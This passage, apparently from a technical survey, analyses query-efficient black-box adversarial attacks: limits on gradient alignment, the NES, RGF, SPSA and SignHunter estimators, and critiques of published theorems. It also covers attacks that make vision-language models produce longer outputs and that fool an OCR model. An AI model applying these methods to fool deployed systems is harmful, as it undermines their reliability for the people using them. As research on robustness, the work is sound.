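Now let the q probes be orthonormal and randomly oriented, and add further directions until there are d axes at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between g* and all d axes add up to 1. A random orientation treats every axis alike, so each squared cosine has an expected value of 1/d. The q axes that the attacker probes therefore contribute

E[γ²] = q/d

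This holds for every gradient. Cheng and colleagues obtain the same result by showing that, for each probe uᵢ, the matrix uᵢuᵢᵀ averages to the identity divided by d. Probing randomly chosen coordinate axes gives the same average. For example, the gradient (3, 4, 0) has squared alignments of 0.36, 0.64 and 0 with the three axes, which average 1/3.

With randomly oriented probes and q far below d, γ² varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of about √(2/q) times its mean. For 100 probes, that is 14% for γ², or about 7% for γ.

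### Can later probes learn from earlier ones?

Definition 1 allows the attacker to choose each probe after seeing the previous readings. Without prior knowledge, this freedom is worth nothing.

An attacker with no prior knowledge of direction considers g* equally likely to point anywhere. After i orthonormal probes, the attacker knows the part of g* in their span and, if the gradient's length is also known, has a limit on the length of the remainder. The attacker still knows nothing about where the remainder points within the other d − i dimensions. The next probe may as well be orthogonal to the earlier ones, since the attacker can already calculate the reading for any part of it that lies in their span. By symmetry, every such probe captures an expected fraction 1/(d − i) of the remaining squared length.

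The expected share of the squared length that q probes miss is therefore

(1 − 1/d)(1 − 1/(d − 1)) ⋯ (1 − 1/(d − q + 1)) = (d − q)/d

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The expected share captured is q/d, whatever rule the attacker uses to choose the probes. A large first reading is good news about the first direction, but it does not help the attacker decide where to look next.

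A method that beats an expected squared alignment of q/d on some gradients must do worse on others, since its average over all directions is q/d. No method can therefore guarantee more than q/d in the worst case. Random orthonormal probing achieves q/d on every gradient, so its guarantee holds even if some directions are more likely than others. The expected alignment itself is at most √(q/d), because the average of a quantity never exceeds the square root of the average of its square.

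The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The readings are exact. Rounding and noise change the problem, and lower bounds for noisy values are a separate subject.
- All the probes measure the gradient at the same input, over distances short enough for the loss to be linear.
- The attacker has no reason to expect some directions more than others.

Real attacks most clearly violate the last assumption. An attacker who finds a steep slope in one corner of a picture has reason to probe that corner again only if they believe that pixels with steep slopes cluster together. Another kind of prior knowledge would be that the gradient is sparse, with a few components accounting for most of it. The q/d limit is a baseline for measuring how much such knowledge adds.

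### The limit on ordinary pictures

The same number of probes provides very different alignments on different datasets, because d varies so much.

| Picture | Input values d | Alignment from 100 directions | Directions needed for γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 grey | 784 | 0.36 | 31 |
| CIFAR10, 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 0.18 | 123 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 0.026 | 6,000 |
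| ImageNet, 299×299 colour | 268,203 | 0.019 | 10,700 |

Each alignment is √(q/d). The last column, γ²d, is the number of queries needed to reach an alignment of γ = 0.2 in a single batch. At 299×299, this number exceeds the 10,000 queries that Ilyas and colleagues allowed for a whole attack.

The figure of 0.2 also applies roughly to attacks with an ℓ∞ limit. If the gradient's components are normally distributed and the estimate from random directions is poor, the normalised inner product ρ of the sign step is close to γ. Reproducing the single-step experiment in which 20% of the signs were known would therefore take about 10,700 directions per picture.

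Larger pictures are not necessarily harder to attack, however. The alignment from a fixed number of probes falls as 1/√d, but if the pattern that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found holds, the required alignment ρ also falls as 1/√d when the limit per pixel is fixed. The two effects then cancel, and the number of queries needed does not depend on the size of the picture. With a fixed ℓ2 limit, the required alignment does not fall in this way, so larger pictures need more queries.

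An attacker who gets much less information per query still keeps most of this alignment. *QEBA* (2020) studies attacks that see only the winning label, and so learn whether each probe moves towards or away from a label change, but not by how much. With B orthogonal probes in m dimensions, the expected alignment is c√(B/m), where c is between 2/π and 1. In the paper's example of a 224×224 image and 100 probes, the alignment is about 0.02. In high dimensions, c is close to √(2/π), or about 0.80, which is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable. Seeing only signs therefore reduces the alignment by about a fifth, and an attacker would need about 57% more probes to make up for it.

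### A budget for the whole attack

Most attacks spread their queries over many steps. The total number needed is easiest to calculate in an idealised case where the perturbation has an ℓ2 limit and the loss is exactly linear throughout the permitted region, so that g* never changes.

Let each of T steps use a new batch of q random directions, independent of the earlier ones. As the earlier calculation for repeated poor steps showed, the total movement has a squared alignment of Tγ²/(1 + (T − 1)γ²). Substituting γ² = q/d, and writing Q = qT for the number of directions probed in the whole attack, gives

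net squared alignment ≈ Q/(d + Q − q) ≈ Q/(d + Q)

where the last form applies when a batch is small compared with d.

An attacker who uses the full permitted radius needs a total alignment of γ₁, the fraction of that radius that would be enough with the exact gradient. Setting Q/(d + Q) equal to γ₁² and solving for Q gives

Q ≈ dγ₁²/(1 − γ₁²)

For d = 268,203 and γ₁ = 0.1, this is about 2,700 directions. Halving γ₁ to 0.05 reduces the number to about 670, and doubling γ₁ to 0.2 raises it to about 11,200. The number of directions depends far more on the size of the perturbation limit than on any detail of the probing.

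A result about random subspaces also supports the calculation. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derives how far an input must move to change its label if it can move only within a random m-dimensional subspace. For an affine classifier, whose class scores are linear functions of the input plus constants, this distance is about √(d/m) times the shortest distance in any direction. An attacker with γ₁ = 0.1 is allowed ten times the shortest distance, so it needs √(d/m) = 10. That gives m = 0.01d, or about 2,680 directions, if all the readings go into one projection.

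The paper's Theorem 1 is also quite precise at this scale. With 1,000 labels and m = 2,682, the distance is between 9.4 and 10.7 times the shortest one, with probability at least 98%.

For curved decision boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues' result requires the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side to have a large enough radius. When m is 1% of d, the radius must be at least about 500 times the distance from the picture to the boundary. At the most curvature this allows, the extra movement could still be up to 45% more than √(d/m) predicts. They report that their estimates were very accurate for state-of-the-art networks of the time, which suggests that boundaries are often flat enough for a linear calculation to be useful.

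The formula for Q also assumes a well-chosen step length. In the example with γ₁ = 0.1 and batches of 100, the attacker takes 27 steps, each about 0.19 times the permitted radius, and reaches the limit just as the label changes. With steps of 0.05 times the radius, the same attacker would need about 104 steps and 10,400 directions, and would move only about half as far as permitted. In a linear region, short steps waste queries because they leave some of the permitted movement unused. A real attacker does not know γ₁, so it cannot set the step length exactly.

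Other simplifications make the budget too high. In the earlier two-label example, the curvature of cross-entropy made the linear threshold 2.7 times too strict. Since Q grows with the square of γ₁, the same error would make the budget about seven times too large. The attacker could also keep every reading and solve one system of Q equations, instead of discarding each batch after its step. In an exactly linear region, this would give a squared alignment of Q/d, which is 1% higher at Q = 2,700 and twice as high at Q = d.

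### Why batch size barely matters

An attacker with 2,700 probes could take 27 steps with 100 probes each or 270 steps with 10 each. Progress per step is proportional to the squared alignment, γ², which is proportional to the number of probes per step, q. The smaller batches therefore make a tenth of the progress per step over ten times as many steps, so each probe contributes the same amount either way. In the linear calculation, batch size only changes the net squared alignment from Q/(d + Q) to Q/(d + Q − q). Going from batches of one to a single batch of 2,700 raises it by about 1%.

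The same cancellation appears in optimisation theory. Cheng and colleagues note that their bound on the total number of queries does not depend on q. In *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Lin, Song and Xu (2025) prove that for smooth functions, convex or not, the guarantee for the projection estimator depends only on the total number of probes.

Lin and colleagues find that batch size does matter in other cases, and call the contrast a stark dichotomy. If the attacker averages the readings instead of projecting, the guaranteed gain per probe is proportional to 1/(q + d + 1), so one probe per step is always best. For a 299×299 picture, however, the advantage over batches of 100 is only 0.04%. With projection on strongly convex functions, it is best to probe all d directions before each step. If the greatest curvature is ten times the least, this takes about 5% fewer queries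 than one probe per step. The saving in queries becomes large only when curvature is nearly the same in all directions, because a single exact step then almost solves the problem.

One of their experiments shows a larger effect than the theory predicts. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 0.6 billion parameters, using 20,000 loss evaluations and batches of 1, 10 or 100 probes. They tuned the step length separately for each batch size. Averaging worked best with one probe per step and progressively worse with more, which they present as confirmation of their theorems. But if all the parameters were being updated, their formula predicts a difference of less than one part in a million. Something outside the formula must have caused the rest, perhaps noise in the loss or strong curvature in only a few directions. Similar effects could occur in an image attack,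 so the cancellation is a starting point for choosing q, which still needs tuning.

With one-sided differences, batches of one use two queries per direction, while batches of 100 use 1.01. Very small batches also work poorly with PGD's fixed step length. In a linear region with Q far below d, fixed-length steps retain 64% of the net squared alignment with batches of one, 95% with batches of 10 and 99.5% with batches of 100. Making each step proportional to the measured slope recovers the loss. An attacker who changes q must also change the step length, because the best length is proportional to γ.

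### Three theorems about least squares

Ilyas and colleagues argued that the random-direction attacks of 2018 were already close to optimal for an attacker with no prior knowledge. They supported this with three theorems about least squares, which chooses the estimate that best fits the readings. When q is less than d, many estimates fit perfectly, and the least-squares estimate is the shortest of them, the projection Pg*.

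Theorem 1 compares the projection with the estimate from NES, their earlier random-direction method. With directions drawn from a bell-curve distribution and scaled to have an average squared length of one, the NES estimate is AᵀAg*. It weights each direction by its reading and skips the correction for overlap. The theorem bounds the difference between the two estimates' inner products with the gradient. Up to a constant, the bound is

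√((q/d) log³(q/p)) ‖g*‖₂²

with probability at least 1 − p. It shrinks to zero as q/d does, and Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the methods are essentially equivalent.

The bound is too loose to be useful because the inner products shrink faster than it does. For d = 300,000 and q = 100, Ilyas and colleagues give the bound as 1.25‖g*‖₂². Both inner products are about (q/d)‖g*‖₂², or 0.00033‖g*‖₂², so the bound on their difference is about 3,750 times larger than either one. It would hold even if NES had no useful alignment with the gradient. The difference can never exceed ‖g*‖₂² anyway, because a projection's inner product with the gradient is at most ‖g*‖₂² and the NES inner product is never negative.

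Even 1.25 appears to be too low. With natural logarithms, the precise formula in the paper's appendix gives about 5 at 95% confidence and at least 2.5 for any probability. Much of the excess comes from a step in the proof that bounds a sum of q squared readings by d times the largest possible value, when q times would be enough. Replacing d with q makes the bound 3,000 times smaller, but at 95% confidence it is still about five times the inner products.

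A better argument starts from an identity in the same proof. The difference between the two inner products is exactly

(Ag*)ᵀ[(AAᵀ)⁻¹ − I](Ag*)

The NES inner product is the squared length of Ag*, so the difference between the two inner products, as a fraction of the NES one, is at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of (AAᵀ)⁻¹ − I. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, so AAᵀ is close to the identity. Lin and colleagues prove that its distance from the identity is of order √(q/d). When the entries of A are Gaussian, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ typically lie between about (1 − √(q/d))² and (1 + √(q/d))², which here means between 0.964 and 1.037. The two inner products therefore differ by less than 4%.

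The two alignments are even closer. Given that range of eigenvalues, the Kantorovich inequality implies that the NES alignment is at least (1 − q/d)/(1 + q/d) times the projection's, or 99.93%. So Ilyas and colleagues were right about the equivalence for ImageNet, although Theorem 1 does not prove it. On MNIST, where 100 probes are more than an eighth of the number of dimensions, the correction for overlap makes a visible difference.

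### Why no estimate is unbiased

Theorem 2 states that, for a fixed matrix A and readings with independent Gaussian noise, least squares is the minimum-variance unbiased estimator. An unbiased estimate equals the true gradient on average over the noise. Ilyas and colleagues apply the theorem to the case q = d. The claim holds in that case if the probes are linearly independent, but an attacker who can make d probes doesn't need to save queries.

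When q is below d, no unbiased estimator exists. For example, the gradients (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) give the same readings along the first two axes, with or without noise. Any estimator that uses only those readings therefore has the same average for both gradients, and that average cannot equal both. The least-squares estimate averages to Pg*, so it misses the entire component of g* outside the probed directions.

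The proof in the appendix does not restrict q, but it fails when q is less than d. It relies on the Cramér–Rao bound, which uses the inverse of the Fisher information matrix to limit the precision of unbiased estimators. This matrix measures how much information the readings give about each component, and here it equals AᵀA divided by the noise variance. It is a d × d matrix of rank q, so when q is less than d it has no inverse, and the proof's last step multiplies by that inverse.

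Randomly chosen probes allow a weaker kind of unbiasedness, in which the estimate is correct on average over the choice of probes. The projection of g* averages to (q/d)g* over all orientations, so multiplying it by d/q gives such an estimate. Cheng and colleagues use this rescaling in an accelerated method that needs an unbiased estimate. The rescaling changes only the estimate's length, so it does not affect the alignment.

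Rescaling the projection changes only its length, but it greatly increases the mean squared error. For q = 100 and d = 268,203, the expected squared error is 0.9996‖g*‖₂² for the plain projection and about 2,681‖g*‖₂² for the rescaled one. Lin and colleagues derive errors of (d − q)/d for projection and (d + 1)/q for averaging, both in units of ‖g*‖₂², and take the gap as evidence that projection uses the readings far more effectively. But for these values of q and d, the averaging error is 2,682, almost the same as for the rescaled projection. Nearly all of projection's apparent advantage is therefore a difference in length, which PGD discards.

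Theorem 3 covers the case that matters to attackers, where q is far below d. Ilyas and colleagues take it from a 1994 paper by Ron Meir on combining least-squares estimators. According to the theorem, the shortest estimator that reproduces every reading exactly has the least variance of all such estimators, and also the least error, because they all have the same bias. The equal-bias condition is restrictive, because every estimate that fits the readings has the form Pg* + z, where z is a guess at the unprobed part, and different guesses have different biases. The shortest estimate sets z to zero, which is the best choice when the unprobed part is equally likely to point either way. An attacker with a good guess can fit the same readings with smaller error and higher alignment.

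## How do random-direction estimators work, and how do they differ?

An attacker who knows nothing about the gradient's direction can expect an estimate whose squared alignment with the gradient is at most q/d. On large images, the common random-direction estimators all come within a fraction of a percent of that limit. They differ mainly in how many queries they use for each direction.

### Four ways to sample directions

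All of these methods follow the same steps at the current input:

1. Draw q random directions u₁, …, u_q.
2. Query the loss a short distance along each one.
3. Turn each change in the loss into a slope, sᵢ ≈ ⟨g*, uᵢ⟩.
4. Multiply each direction by its slope and average the results.

The estimate is therefore ĝ = (s₁u₁ + … + s_q u_q)/q, the average of the sampled directions after reversing those that lead downhill.

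Natural evolution strategies (NES) instead aim to maximise the average loss over a cloud of random points around the picture x. The NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues uses points x + σu, where the entries of u are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the cloud. The gradient of this average is the mean of L(x + σu)u/σ, so an attacker can estimate it from loss values alone.

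In that form the estimate is very noisy. Near x, the term L(x + σu)u/σ is about (L(x)/σ)u + ⟨g*, u⟩u, and only the second part carries information about the gradient. If the loss is 1, σ is 0.001 and the gradient has length 5, the first coefficient is 1,000 and the second is typically about 5. Ilyas and colleagues remove the first part with antithetic sampling, which queries both x + σu and x − σu for every u. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels L(x) and leaves a two-sided finite difference. (Their algorithm queries the probability p of the target label instead of the loss. With exact readings this does not change the estimated line, because the gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p.)

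The random gradient-free estimator (RGF) measures L(x) once and subtracts it from each L(x + σu). *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses the slope [L(x + σu) − L(x)]/σ and, in its analysis, draws each u uniformly from all unit vectors.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) sets every entry of u to +1 or −1 at random, so each query moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount. It normally uses two-sided differences. Suppose g* = (3, 4, 0) and the attacker draws (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). The slopes along these directions are 7 and −1. Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (7, 7, −7) and (−1, 1, −1), which average to (3, 4, −4). This estimate has an alignment of 0.78 with g*.

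The two directions in the example overlap slightly, because their inner product is −1 instead of 0. Orthogonal sampling avoids this overlap. In *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences*, Rando, Traoré and colleagues (2025) fill a d × q matrix with draws from a normal distribution. They then apply a QR factorisation, which converts the columns into unit vectors at right angles to one another. They measure a one-sided slope along each column, add up the columns weighted by their slopes, and multiply the sum by d/q, which changes only its length.

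### The covariance formula

Cheng and colleagues score an estimator by how closely it can match the true gradient once someone has chosen the best fixed multiplier b for it:

min over b ≥ 0 of E‖g* − bĝ‖₂²

The multiplier makes the score independent of the estimator's overall scale. Their Theorem 1 gives this error for any independent directions of length one. The answer depends on their distribution only through the matrix C = E[uuᵀ], which describes how much the sampling favours each direction. (C is the covariance of the directions when they average to zero.) The minimum error is (1 − F)‖g*‖₂², where

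F = (g*ᵀCg*)² / (‖g*‖₂² [(1 − 1/q) g*ᵀC²g* + (1/q) g*ᵀCg*])

The derivation uses the mean and the mean squared length of a single weighted direction, ⟨g*, u⟩u. The mean is Cg*, and because u has length one, the mean squared length is g*ᵀCg*. Averaging q independent copies keeps the mean and divides the variance by q, so the mean squared length of ĝ is the expression in square brackets. Choosing the best b then gives the formula.

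For uniform sampling, C is the identity matrix divided by d. This makes g*ᵀCg* equal to ‖g*‖₂²/d and g*ᵀC²g* equal to ‖g*‖₂²/d², so

F = (1/d²) / [(1 − 1/q)/d² + 1/(qd)] = q/(d + q − 1)

The formula also shows that an attacker could raise F by favouring some directions. Suppose again that g* = (3, 4, 0). With one probe along an axis drawn at random from all three, F is 1/3. If the attacker draws only from the first two axes, F rises to 1/2.

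SPSA directions all have length √d, so dividing them by √d turns them into unit vectors with the same C as uniform sampling, and F is again q/(d + q − 1). NES directions vary in length, so Theorem 1 does not cover them directly, but the same calculation works. If the entries have mean 0, variance 1 and average fourth power κ, the result is

F = q/(d + q + κ − 2)

κ is 1 for random signs and 3 for normal draws, so NES has F = q/(d + q + 1). On a 299×299 colour picture, with d = 268,203, the difference between SPSA and NES is less than one part in 100,000.

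### Quality, squared alignment and expected cosine

F is not the expected cosine, nor is it exactly the expected squared alignment. It uses the same multiplier b for every run, whereas PGD rescales each estimate separately. For example, if an estimator returns the exact direction with length 1 in half of its runs and a vector of length 10 at right angles to the gradient in the other half, the expected alignment and expected squared alignment are both 0.5. But F is only 0.005, because the long vectors dominate the squared error.

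By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, F can never exceed the expected squared alignment. The estimate also lies in the span of the probed directions, where the best possible squared alignment averages q/d. For uniform independent sampling, this puts E[γ²] between two limits:

q/(d + q − 1) ≤ E[γ²] ≤ q/d

With 50 directions on a 299×299 picture, the limits differ by less than 0.02%.

The expected cosine is smaller than the square root of the expected squared alignment. With a single probe in a high-dimensional space, the square root is 1/√d and the expected cosine is about 0.80/√d, which is about 20% smaller. With 50 probes, the expected cosine is about 0.5% smaller. Cheng and colleagues approximate the expected cosine by √(q/(d + q − 1)) and report that this works well in practice.

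### Do orthogonal directions help?

Orthogonal directions give an expected squared alignment of exactly q/d, so their advantage over independent directions depends on this ratio.

| Input and number of directions | F, independent uniform directions | E[γ²], orthogonal directions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 299×299, q = 50 | 0.0001864 | 0.0001864 |
| CIFAR10, q = 100 | 0.0315 | 0.0326 |
| MNIST, q = 100 | 0.113 | 0.128 |
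| Any large input, q = d | about 0.5 | 1 |

Rando and colleagues attribute the advantage to orthogonality preventing redundant or similar directions. That is a good explanation for the sum, which counts the overlap between two directions twice. But slopes measured along non-orthogonal directions need not contain less information. With probability one, d independent uniform directions span the whole space, so exact slopes along them determine the gradient. An attacker who corrects for overlap with the Gram matrix gets the same expected squared alignment, q/d, as with orthogonal directions.

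In the SPSA example, the corrected weights are 2.5 and 0.5 instead of 7 and −1. The estimate becomes (3, 2, −2), and its alignment rises from 0.78 to 0.82 without another query.

Both remedies need a number of arithmetic operations proportional to dq². For 50 directions on a 299×299 picture, dq² is about 670 million, and squared alignment improves by less than 0.02%. Rando and colleagues, working on the different task of minimising a sum of many functions, report that orthogonal directions allowed larger steps and faster convergence. Such gains are plausible where q is a sizeable fraction of d, but in an ImageNet attack with 50 or 100 directions per step, the directions have almost no overlap to remove.

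### One query per direction or two

One-sided differences use q + 1 queries per estimate and two-sided differences use 2q, so an attacker who uses 100 queries on one estimate can probe 99 directions with the first method or 50 with the second. On a 299×299 picture, these give alignments of about 0.019 and 0.014. If the slopes are equally accurate, one-sided differences give almost twice the squared alignment for the same number of queries. The baseline may not require an extra query, since an attacker who checks whether the current picture already fools the model has just measured L(x).

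The one-sided version's saving over a whole attack depends on whether the attacker uses it to make fewer queries per step or to probe more directions. If both versions probe the same q directions per step, they need the same number of steps, and the two-sided version uses almost twice as many queries overall. If both make the same number of queries per step, the one-sided version has about √2 times the alignment. With steps of fixed length that stay inside the perturbation limit, it then needs about 1/√2 as many steps, so the two-sided version uses about 1.4 times as many queries.

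Hayes (2018), in *A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, tested both the difference formula and the distribution of the directions. He attacked 1,000 ImageNet-like pictures of 299×299 pixels with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Each attack had to produce the label that the model considered least likely, within a million queries. Besides NES and SPSA, he tried directions whose entries are uniform between −1 and 1, a variant known as RDSA. All the two-sided attacks succeeded on every picture, with these median numbers of queries at three probe lengths δ:

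| Entries of each direction | F | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 (SPSA) | q/(d + q − 1) | 14,586 | 17,442 | 19,916 |
| Uniform (RDSA) | q/(d + q − 0.2) | 13,719 | 18,564 | 19,635 |
| Normal (NES) | q/(d + q + 1) | 14,815 | 17,723 | 20,222 |

The medians in each column differ by at most 8%, and RDSA has the lowest median in two columns and the highest in the third. Hayes concludes that the choice of distribution is largely unimportant, as the formula for F predicts.

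The choice between one-sided and two-sided differences mattered much more. At a probe length of δ = 0.0001, one-sided SPSA needed a median of 10,244 queries and succeeded 99.89% of the time. The two-sided version needed 1.94 times as many queries, close to the factor of two expected when both use the same number of directions per step. However, one-sided SPSA succeeded on fewer than 10% of pictures at δ = 0.01, so its advantage depends on the probe length.

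### NES and RGF on ImageNet

Cheng and colleagues compared NES with RGF in untargeted attacks on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images. For the ℓ2 attacks, they limited the perturbation to √(0.001d), which is 16.4 for a 299×299 image. That is more than three times the limit of 5 that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used on ImageNet. PGD used a step size of 2. RGF used 50 directions per estimate, and an attack failed if it needed more than 10,000 queries. The ℓ∞ attacks had a limit of 0.05 and a step size of 0.005.

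On Inception-v3 under ℓ2, NES succeeded on 95.5% of images with an average of 1,718 queries, and RGF succeeded on 97.7% with an average of 1,309. RGF also did better than NES on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and under ℓ∞. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Network and norm | NES: success, average queries | RGF: success, average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ℓ2 | 95.5%, 1,718 | 97.7%, 1,309 |
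| VGG-16, ℓ2 | 98.7%, 1,081 | 99.8%, 749 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 98.4%, 969 | 99.6%, 673 |
| Inception-v3, ℓ∞ | 87.5%, 1,850 | 94.4%, 1,565 |
| VGG-16, ℓ∞ | 95.6%, 1,477 | 98.8%, 1,064 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 94.5%, 1,405 | 99.4%, 990 |

Averaging query counts over successful attacks alone favors the method that fails more often, because it leaves out that method's hardest images. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, NES uses 1.4 to 1.6 times as many queries as RGF under ℓ2, and 1.4 to 1.8 times as many under ℓ∞. NES's extra query per direction would by itself produce a ratio between about 1.4 and 2, so it could account for the whole difference. This range can't be narrowed because Cheng and colleagues give a batch size for RGF but not for NES. The results are therefore no evidence that directions of fixed length are better than directions drawn from a normal distribution.

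The RGF figures also show that these attacks needed little alignment with the gradient. At 51 queries per step, 1,309 queries allow about 26 steps. Each estimate has an alignment of about 0.014, so if the gradient stayed constant, 26 steps of length 2 would move the picture only about 0.7 along it, or about 4% of the permitted distance. The random sideways movement would be about 10, still within the limit.

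RGF lost most of its advantage over NES when Cheng and colleagues attacked defended models. Under ℓ2, NES succeeded more often against JPEG compression (47.3% vs. 41.5%) and random resizing and padding (23.2% vs. 19.5%). RGF did slightly better when a network first removed noise from the image (50.3% vs. 48.0%). One possible reason is that these defences disturb the loss values, which can affect one-sided and two-sided differences differently.

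SPSA succeeded on 9.6% of pictures against the random defence, less than half the NES rate, although the two estimators have practically the same F. The two attacks probably differed in something besides the distribution of the directions, such as the step size or the probe length.

### A bound on length is not a bound on direction

Ilyas and colleagues support their NES estimator with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss theorem, which concerns how well random projections preserve lengths. Under their bound, the squared length of the estimate is between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times that of the true gradient, with probability at least 1 − 2p. This requires on the order of δ⁻² log(1/p) directions, where δ is the permitted error, not a probe length.

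*VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) restates this bound as a theorem and describes the estimate as "theoretically guaranteed". Its attack alters images so that vision-language models, which generate text about pictures, produce longer answers and use more computing power.

A bound on an estimate's length cannot guarantee that its direction is useful. For example, the vector (0, 0, 5) has the same length as the gradient (3, 4, 0) but is perpendicular to it. The number of directions required for the bound does not depend on d, whereas the alignment from q random directions falls as 1/√d.

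The bound holds for the measured slopes but not for the estimate that NES returns. With normally distributed directions, the average of the squared slopes is close to ‖g*‖₂² even when q is modest. But the estimate is a sum of long vectors in d dimensions, and its mean squared length is (d + q + 1)/q times the gradient's squared length. With 50 directions on a 299×299 image, the estimate is about 73 times as long as the gradient.

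Cheng and colleagues apply the same fact about readings correctly, using ten random slopes to estimate only the gradient's length. Wang and colleagues' experimental results do not depend on the theorem. Their attack lengthened one model's output by 128% on average, which is evidence that the estimates were useful in that setting.

### Why alignment still depends on d

A second misreading confuses the number of queries an estimate uses with its accuracy. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attack DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes images of documents, seeing only the transcribed text. They estimate the gradient from two-sided differences along normally distributed directions. In a figure caption, they state that the estimate aligns with the true gradient using 2q queries, independent of d.

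The attacker chooses q, the number of random directions, so the number of queries per estimate doesn't depend on d, the number of input values. But the estimate's alignment with the true gradient, measured by cosine similarity, is about √(q/d), so it falls as d grows. With 50 directions, the alignment is about 0.014 for a 299×299 colour image and 0.004 for a 1,024×1,024 one. The larger image would need about 590 directions to reach 0.014.

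Under an ℓ∞ limit, larger images may still need no more queries overall if the pattern that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found holds. That would be a property of the model, not something the estimator guarantees.

The idea of a "true gradient" is also problematic in this attack, because the loss measures the similarity between two pieces of text, so it changes in jumps and is flat between them. Random probes can at best estimate the gradient of the loss averaged over nearby images. In their pilot experiment, Sun and colleagues had finished attacking nine pages, and none reached their threshold for a successful untargeted attack. Low alignment is one of several possible reasons.

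### Estimating only the signs

An ℓ∞ step uses only the gradient's signs, so Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly proposed searching for the signs directly. Their goal is to find the vector of +1s and −1s that differs from the true gradient's signs in the fewest positions, a count known as the Hamming distance.

This goal has the same solution as maximising the directional derivative, and they call the two equivalent, but they can rank imperfect answers differently. For g* = (3, 4, 12), getting only the last sign wrong gives a Hamming distance of 1 and a directional derivative of 3 + 4 − 12 = −5. Getting the first two wrong gives a Hamming distance of 2 but a directional derivative of −3 − 4 + 12 = +5, so the attacker should prefer the vector with two wrong signs.

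The Hamming formulation provides a weaker guarantee than it appears to. Even with exact Hamming distances, recovering every possible sign vector would take at least d/log₂(d + 1) queries, or about 14,900 for a 299×299 image. This is a lower bound, so it does not show that any method can succeed with that few, and a loss query does not return a Hamming distance. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried to calculate approximate distances from the loss, but known search methods performed poorly with the errors.

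The algorithm they recommend, SignHunter, works with the loss directly:

1. Start with any sign vector s and query the loss at x + εs.
2. Flip all the signs. Keep the change if the loss is at least as high as the best so far, and otherwise undo it.
3. Do the same for the first half of the signs and then the second half, then for each quarter, each eighth and so on, down to single signs.

For example, let g* = (3, −4, 12, 1) and start with four plus signs, which give a slope of 12. Flipping all four gives −12, so the algorithm undoes the change. Flipping the first half gives 14, so the algorithm keeps that change, even though it corrects the second sign and makes the first one wrong. Flipping the second half lowers the slope, so the algorithm undoes it. It then tries each sign separately. Flipping the first one back raises the slope to 20, the maximum. The other three flips lower the slope,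 so the algorithm undoes them. The search has used eight queries, or 2d.

If the loss is linear over the distance ε, the last round corrects every remaining wrong sign, because each component contributes to the slope separately. After about 2d queries, the attack is therefore at least as effective as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the signs of the true gradient. Flipping signs one by one would take only d + 1 queries, but flipping large blocks can make faster progress early on.

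Suppose the gradient's components behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. Once the sign-search algorithm has tested m equal blocks separately, it has used about 2m queries, and the normalised inner product ρ averages about √(m/d). With Q queries in total, this is √(Q/(2d)), the same as two-sided random directions achieve. If the gradient has no pattern, searching for signs is therefore no more informative per query than NES.

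SignHunter differs in that it probes at the full distance ε, so every query is a candidate adversarial example and the attack can end after any query. It also has no step size or probe length to tune.

### SignHunter's results

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared SignHunter with NES, the bandit attack from *Prior Convictions* and another sign-based method. They used 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet and allowed 10,000 queries per image. SignHunter was the most efficient at every success rate in nearly all settings. The clear exception was ImageNet under ℓ2, where the bandit attack needed fewer queries for success rates above about 35%. Averaged over datasets and norms, SignHunter failed 3.8 times less often than its competitors and used 2.5 times fewer queries, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the competitors on an artificial loss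 function rather than on the networks themselves, which may have disadvantaged them.

The weaker ℓ2 results are understandable because SignHunter always changes every pixel value by the same amount, about 0.1 on MNIST. Under the same ℓ2 limit, NES could instead change ten pixels by about 0.9 each.

On CIFAR10 under ℓ2, SignHunter failed on 21% of images, compared with 32% for FGSM with the true gradient. Its successful attacks took 692 queries on average, far fewer than the 6,144 needed to test every sign. Where the loss is linear, no sign vector raises it more than the signs of the true gradient. So the result suggests that the loss curves noticeably within the permitted distance, and that measuring the loss at that distance can be more useful than knowing the gradient at the starting point.

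SignHunter was also nearly as effective as full-access attacks against two public models trained to resist adversarial examples. With at most 5,000 queries per image, it reduced accuracy to 91.47% on MNIST and 47.16% on CIFAR10. PGD with true gradients reduced it to 89.71% and 45.71%.

The fastest successes are hard to explain by alignment with a patternless gradient. On an ordinary MNIST classifier with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, SignHunter fooled the model on every image after an average of 12 queries. If the gradient had no pattern, ρ would be about 0.09 after 12 queries. That is equivalent to an exact-gradient step of only 0.026 per pixel, which seems too small to fool a digit classifier every time. In 12 queries, SignHunter can test only blocks of 98 or more pixels.

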